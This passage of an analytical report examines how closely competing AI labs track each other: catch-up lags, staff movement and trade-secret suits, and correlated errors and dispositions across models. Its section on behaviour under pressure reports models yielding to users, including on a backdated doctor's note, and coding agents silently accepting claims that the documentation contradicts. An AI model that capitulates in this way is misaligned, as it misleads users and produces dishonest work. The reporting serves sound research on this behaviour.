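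### How long followers take to catch up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The test was generous, because an open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resamples of the data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag increases to six months. Epoch AI thinks the true lag may be even longer, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their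 best models.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Interconnects estimates that the lag on the general index has ranged from roughly three to seven months since R1, but notes that such indices test models in simple, standardised setups, not with the coding tools they were trained to use.

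Another measure of catching up is how much less computing power a later model needs to reach the same score. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, reports in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the results. Earlier research had found a factor of about 3 a year, but it covered 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining. MIRI expects a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

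Epoch AI's figures show why the range is so wide. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and outscored it with about a sixth of its estimated training compute, or a factor of nearly 3 a year. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 in under six months with about an eleventh of its compute, which would be a factor of about 170 a year. Both comparisons are imprecise, because DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by 7 points and so could have matched it with less compute, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

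Epoch AI argues that much of the progress behind these savings might come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, papers about algorithms would pass on only a small part of that progress, because labs rarely release their training data.

### Why a short lag does not prove copying

Labs that never copied one another could still stay close in performance, because they buy similar chips, read the same public research and aim for the same benchmarks. We can tell from the lag between labs when a follower reached a score, but not how it got there.

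The earlier model of imitation can give a rough upper limit on the copying. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, so suppose that the leader gains one point a month. If a follower does no research of its own and closes a fraction *m* of the gap each month, the gap stops changing at

*G* = (1 − *m*)/*m*

If the follower improves only by copying, a gap of 8 points therefore implies that *m* is 1/9, so it closes about 11% of the gap each month, or about half in six months. If its own research also gains half a point a month, it needs to close only about 6% of the gap each month to stay 8 points behind. If its own research gains a point a month, it can stay 8 points behind without copying anything. An 8-point gap is consistent with any imitation rate from zero to 11% a month.

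Better evidence of copying would come from the details of training recipes. A lab that uses a rival's algorithm under the same name has clearly copied it, and a lab that repeats a rival's unusual and arbitrary choice has probably copied that too. If several labs improved at the same skill soon after a paper appeared, but not before, that would also point to copying.

### Why people carry methods between labs

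Staff who change employers can also carry methods that papers leave out. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's law helps to explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, a technology district near Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced reasonable non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since the nineteenth century.

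Employers in California can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but Gilson thought this a weak substitute for a non-compete clause. It is hard to separate a company's secrets from an engineer's general skill, and hard to prove that a new employer has used them. A non-compete clause avoids both problems by keeping the engineer away from the competitor. Without such clauses, each company loses some knowledge but gains from its neighbours, and companies across the district learn faster. Gilson argued that no company would choose this arrangement alone, because it would give knowledge away without being sure of getting anything back.

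Most leading American AI labs have their headquarters in California, and staff move between them. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. With such a one-sided flow, Anthropic would learn more about OpenAI's methods than OpenAI would about Anthropic's.

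Labs also recruit whole groups. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory led by Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. One of the recruits was Trapit Bansal, who had helped to create OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models. Meta released Muse Spark the following April, and Epoch AI scored it at 155, one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released the month before. The recruits may have helped Meta catch up, but it also had enormous computing power, so we cannot tell how much they contributed.

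DeepSeek seems to have lost few people. A later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper marks only five of nearly 200 authors as having left, none of them among the 18 core contributors. But by then DeepSeek had already published much of its training method.

### Trade-secret suits

The dispute between xAI and OpenAI fits Gilson's account of trade-secret law. xAI sued one of its former engineers in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI claimed that eight employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI revise it. She wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself."

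Lin also dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, she found that xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) names the engineer at the centre of the ruling as Xuechen Li.

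The case suggests that a lab will struggle to hold a competitor responsible for what new recruits know. It is not evidence that xAI's methods reached OpenAI, because there was no trial and the court did not decide whether anyone took anything. Even a successful suit could not make an engineer forget which approaches had failed at their last job, and that knowledge may save the new employer months of work.

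Non-compete clauses can delay the spread of methods through staff moves. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them in Britain to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year. If competitors are only four to six months behind, much of what these people know will be out of date by the time they start.

### Secrecy and the cost of using a recipe

Labs can also publish less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's table has no training compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it has one for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

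A training method is easier to keep secret when few people know it. SignalFire's figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's recruits and 20% of Meta's leave each year. If 50 people know a method and each has an 11% chance of leaving, at least one will almost certainly leave within a year. If only five know it, the chance is about 44%, and not everyone who leaves will join a competitor. But a lab that tells fewer researchers about a method also has fewer people to improve it, so it may slow its own progress as well as its competitors'.

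Even a lab that knows every detail of a training method has to pay for the computing power to use it. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write about 5.3 million answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek also needed a strong base model to start from. Because that base model's weights are open, a university that could not afford to pretrain it can download it and experiment with GRPO on a small scale.

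Some methods help little without a lot of computing power. Epoch AI tested this by adding well-known techniques to a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measuring how much more compute the model would have needed to do as well without each one. It classes layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, as independent of compute because it sped up the much smaller networks of 2016. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper claiming that most of the apparent algorithmic progress in pretraining came from a few techniques that help more as compute grows. If that is right, a small lab could read about every important technique and still gain little from most of them.

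Labs with different budgets would then have different imitation rates. Suppose again that the leader gains one point a month and its followers do no research of their own. A lab with enough chips to close 30% of the gap each month will settle about 2 points behind, while one that can close only 5% will settle 19 points behind, even if its staff have read the same papers.

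## How much competing models still differ

Two models with the same test score can get different questions wrong, or get the same questions wrong but respond differently to an angry user. So we have to measure the remaining variation separately for ability, the content and errors of answers, and dispositions, which are lasting tendencies such as manner, values and willingness to refuse.

### Leaders that last seven weeks

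GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model led for about seven weeks.

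The top-scoring model can change often, though, while the leading company stays the same. If we sort Epoch AI's scores by release date, the record passed between August 2025 and June 2026 from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI made six of these seven models. A customer who always bought the top-scoring model would have switched models six times but left OpenAI only once, for about three weeks.

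The table shows the top-scoring model from each of nine developers as of mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
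| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Claude Fable 5 trails GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so we cannot tell from the index which is better. Only the bottom three models have uncertainty intervals entirely below GPT-5.5 Pro's. Even Grok 4.3 Beta, last in the table, scores only about a point less than GPT-5, which led the index the previous August.

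Buyers who cared only about general ability would find little difference between the models. In the earlier illustration with four labs, a lab one point above the mean grew by 1% in a round. If nine companies of equal size had these scores and followed that rule, customers' choices would raise the average score by less than 0.2 points in a round. Even if customers responded ten times as strongly, the gain would be under 2 points, whereas the leading score rose by 11 points in eight and a half months. But buyers may be choosing by price, speed or one particular skill.

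The gap between American and Chinese models has lasted longer than any single model's lead. Epoch AI reports that American companies have made every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Like the lag between open and closed models, this gap does not show how much the trailing developers copy.

### Correcting for shared right answers

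Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% of them if their mistakes are unrelated. Agreement between models therefore rises as they improve, even if none copies another.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong and measuring how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford.

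| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

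On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, still give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both get wrong. That is 27 percentage points more than if they chose at random. Sharing both a company and an architecture adds only another 14 points. On HELM, accuracy matters much more to this agreement than company does.

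Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models do not count as opposites. Expected agreement is the agreement two unrelated models would reach if their average chances of being right were *a* and *b*. With *n* options per question, it is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).

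Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them if the models were unrelated. If they agree on 81%, then *κ* is 0.16/0.35, or about 0.45. A *κ* of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that companies reusing their own models could not produce the result. On two sets of difficult questions, *κ* rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

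### Shared errors in newer models

Most of the models in these two studies are now old. In 2026, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models that acted as judges of other systems' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Ten judges with that correlation carry about as much information as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

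*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and lists 104 names of nonexistent software packages that all five invented.

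More reassuringly, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on only 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Six is still many more than independent errors would produce. If each model independently got 20% of the science questions wrong, all four would be wrong together on fewer than one question on average. In one of the six cases, all four correctly calculated an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

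*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is. A bank that wants different models to check one another's work may therefore benefit less than it expects from choosing three vendors.

### Whether unrelated models would agree anyway

Kim and colleagues compare models with a test-taker who picks among the wrong options at random, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose that among people who get a question wrong, 70% choose one option, 20% another and 10% the last. Two such people answering independently will give the same wrong answer 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). That is close to the 60% agreement on HELM, so much of the agreement there might come from the questions themselves.

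Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models are in the sample and on the baseline a researcher chooses, including its assumptions about how hard each question is. Jo also warns that with few models, a researcher may attribute all of the agreement to the difficulty of the questions and miss agreement beyond what difficulty explains.

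A raw correlation between models' forecasting errors can be misleading, because every model faces the same outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. If half of the events happen, and three forecasters pick probabilities unrelated to the events or to one another, with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors will still correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.8. The three models may well make similar forecasts, but these correlations are weak evidence of it.

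### Answers with no right answer

Open-ended requests have no single right answer that would make models' responses alike, but similarity is harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 real requests from chatbot users and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for iPhone cases.

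Two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between paired responses with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

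Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. The researchers could not tell whether that is unusual, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided both problems by asking for single words. In the study, 105 models from more than 20 labs answered prompts such as "Name a tree" eight times each. For that prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak". When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared with earlier psychology studies. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly agreed on the second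 choice. For example, when they did not name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time.

Newer models are not always more alike in this test. Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, but the newest generation of Claude models gave less conventional ones. For example, Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight attempts.

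### How models behave under pressure

Dispositions are harder to score than single words. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), Parikh tested 38 models in short conversations where a user pressures the model. One user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous, and another begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

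The way models held firm or gave in depended on which lab made them. Parikh had language models classify the transcripts by 17 kinds of behaviour, six of which differed between labs in a way that release dates did not explain. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered alternatives more than others did. Meta's were more likely to question the user's plan, and OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average, though the classifiers agreed least with a human reader on this category.

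In another of Parikh's tests, 45 models chose between two reasonable options, sometimes with a hint such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The hint made early GPT, Claude and Qwen models slightly or moderately more likely to agree, but made the latest ones 28, 32 and 11 percentage points less likely to agree, respectively.

Coding agents differ more sharply. Parikh gave 14 combinations of model and software a task in which the user makes a claim that the project's documentation contradicts. Over six trials, Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi K3 never went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction, whereas OpenAI's Codex did so every time. The surrounding software also mattered. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six trials in Google's own tool and all six in another tool. The samples are small, and each scenario had only one wording.

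Other evidence on dispositions is mixed. *The One-Word Census* cites a finding from the Center for AI Safety that models rank outcomes almost identically when they have to choose which they value more. But *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compares texts that models from 2024 and 2026 wrote from the same instructions, argues that each model writes in its own idiolect, or personal version of a language. Forced choices between two options may hide differences that appear when models write freely.

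### Likeness without copying

Labs also share internet text, tests and kinds of customer, any of which could make their models alike. Pretraining probably explains much of the similarity in open-ended answers. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors, none about the five subjects they planned to test. The model still used one comparison more than any other for four of those subjects. They then added one example for each subject. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When the example instead compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. The model began using such unusual comparisons only after they repeated the example five to seven times.

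Their experiment holds the base model fixed and changes only the training examples, so it can separate causes that surveys of finished models cannot. It also suggests a limit on distillation, since a lab that trains on a few of its competitor's answers may mostly strengthen what its own base model already tended to write.

Word frequency alone does not explain that inclination. In Parikh's census, "serendipity" ranked 113th in everyday frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Parikh also compared open models at successive stages of training and found that the first round of fine-tuning on example conversations moved them furthest towards the common answers. This fits Fortier and colleagues' account, but the same pattern would appear if labs used similar example conversations.

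Scale may also make models more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that larger models trained from different random starting points become alike faster than smaller ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers 1,314 snapshots of models with three architectures, all trained on the same text, and reports that their behaviour goes through similar phases. No model in either experiment learned from another, so copying cannot explain the likeness.

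Other studies are suggestive but cannot separate the causes. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models judged the features of 300 writing systems and made very similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.91 after correcting for how common each feature is. The paper attributes this to shared training text, but the models' four makers might also have learned from one another's models.

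### What copying would look like

If a lab copies a particular competitor, its model should come to resemble that competitor's model more than others, especially in unusual traits. Shared text or shared tests should make it resemble all competing models about equally.

So far, most comparisons show the second pattern. Parikh found no two models in the census that were significantly closer to each other than chance would predict, though eight answers per category may be too few to detect a modest resemblance. Models from one family did share rare answers, which points to inheritance within a company. In Jiang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V3 was about as similar to one of Alibaba's models as to GPT-4o, and the GPT models were fairly similar to models from many other families.

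Kim and colleagues found one exception. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the models. Training on the same internet text is very unlikely to explain such a close match between only two of the 71 models. One model may derive from the other, or both from a third.

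In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared likeness within and between six model families, using 32 models' answers to 10,000 questions. For 21 of the models, the most similar model was in the same family, while about five would be expected by chance. Models from different families also grew more alike over time. However, the questions came from public tests, most of which have right answers, and the measure did not correct for accuracy, so part of this trend may only reflect newer models being right more often. The trend may also be steeper because it includes GPT-2, a 2019 model that was very different from all the others.

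*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports that, when recommending brands to shoppers, assistants from different companies overlook the same little-known brands but choose differently among the brands they know. It attributes the shared omissions to shared sources and the different choices to each company's later training.

A stronger test would compare one lab's models from before and after it trained on a known competitor's outputs. If the later models' answers were closer to that competitor's and further from everyone else's, shared training text would be a poor explanation for the change.

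### Copying and innovation, trait by trait

Shared causes complicate the earlier model of imitation, in which variation settles where innovation adds as much as copying removes. We can think of shared pretraining text as pulling every model towards the same fixed point, such as a preference for the tree most popular online. This pull shrinks the differences between models, as copying does, but it also gradually erases new traits, which copying the leader would spread to other labs.

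The evidence on ability suggests a lot of innovation and probably a lot of copying. The lead could not change every seven weeks unless someone kept improving. The spread in ability has stayed small while the frontier advances about a point a month, so followers must be improving nearly as fast. Reasoning models were adopted quickly, which suggests that copying helped.

The similarity of competing models' everyday answers and errors seems to come more from little innovation than from fast copying. Few labs have any reason to make their models name a different tree, so few new differences arise, and training on shared text removes some of those that do. Claude Fable 5's answers of gouda and mango show that a lab's training choices can still produce a stable difference, whether or not the lab intended it. Copying may matter more for errors in reasoning and coding, because labs train heavily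 on those skills and Anthropic says its competitors have collected millions of Claude's answers in those areas.

There is evidence that competing models' dispositions have converged in some ways and stayed distinct in others. Models from several labs have become better at resisting pressure at about the same time, either because labs copied one another's fixes or because they all heard the same complaints about flattery. Manner has remained distinctive. If labs copied one another's manner fast enough to close 10% of the remaining differences every month, and nothing renewed those differences, only 28% of them would be left after a year. Parikh's labs have kept recognisable habits across several releases, so either they rarely copy manner or each keeps recreating its own.
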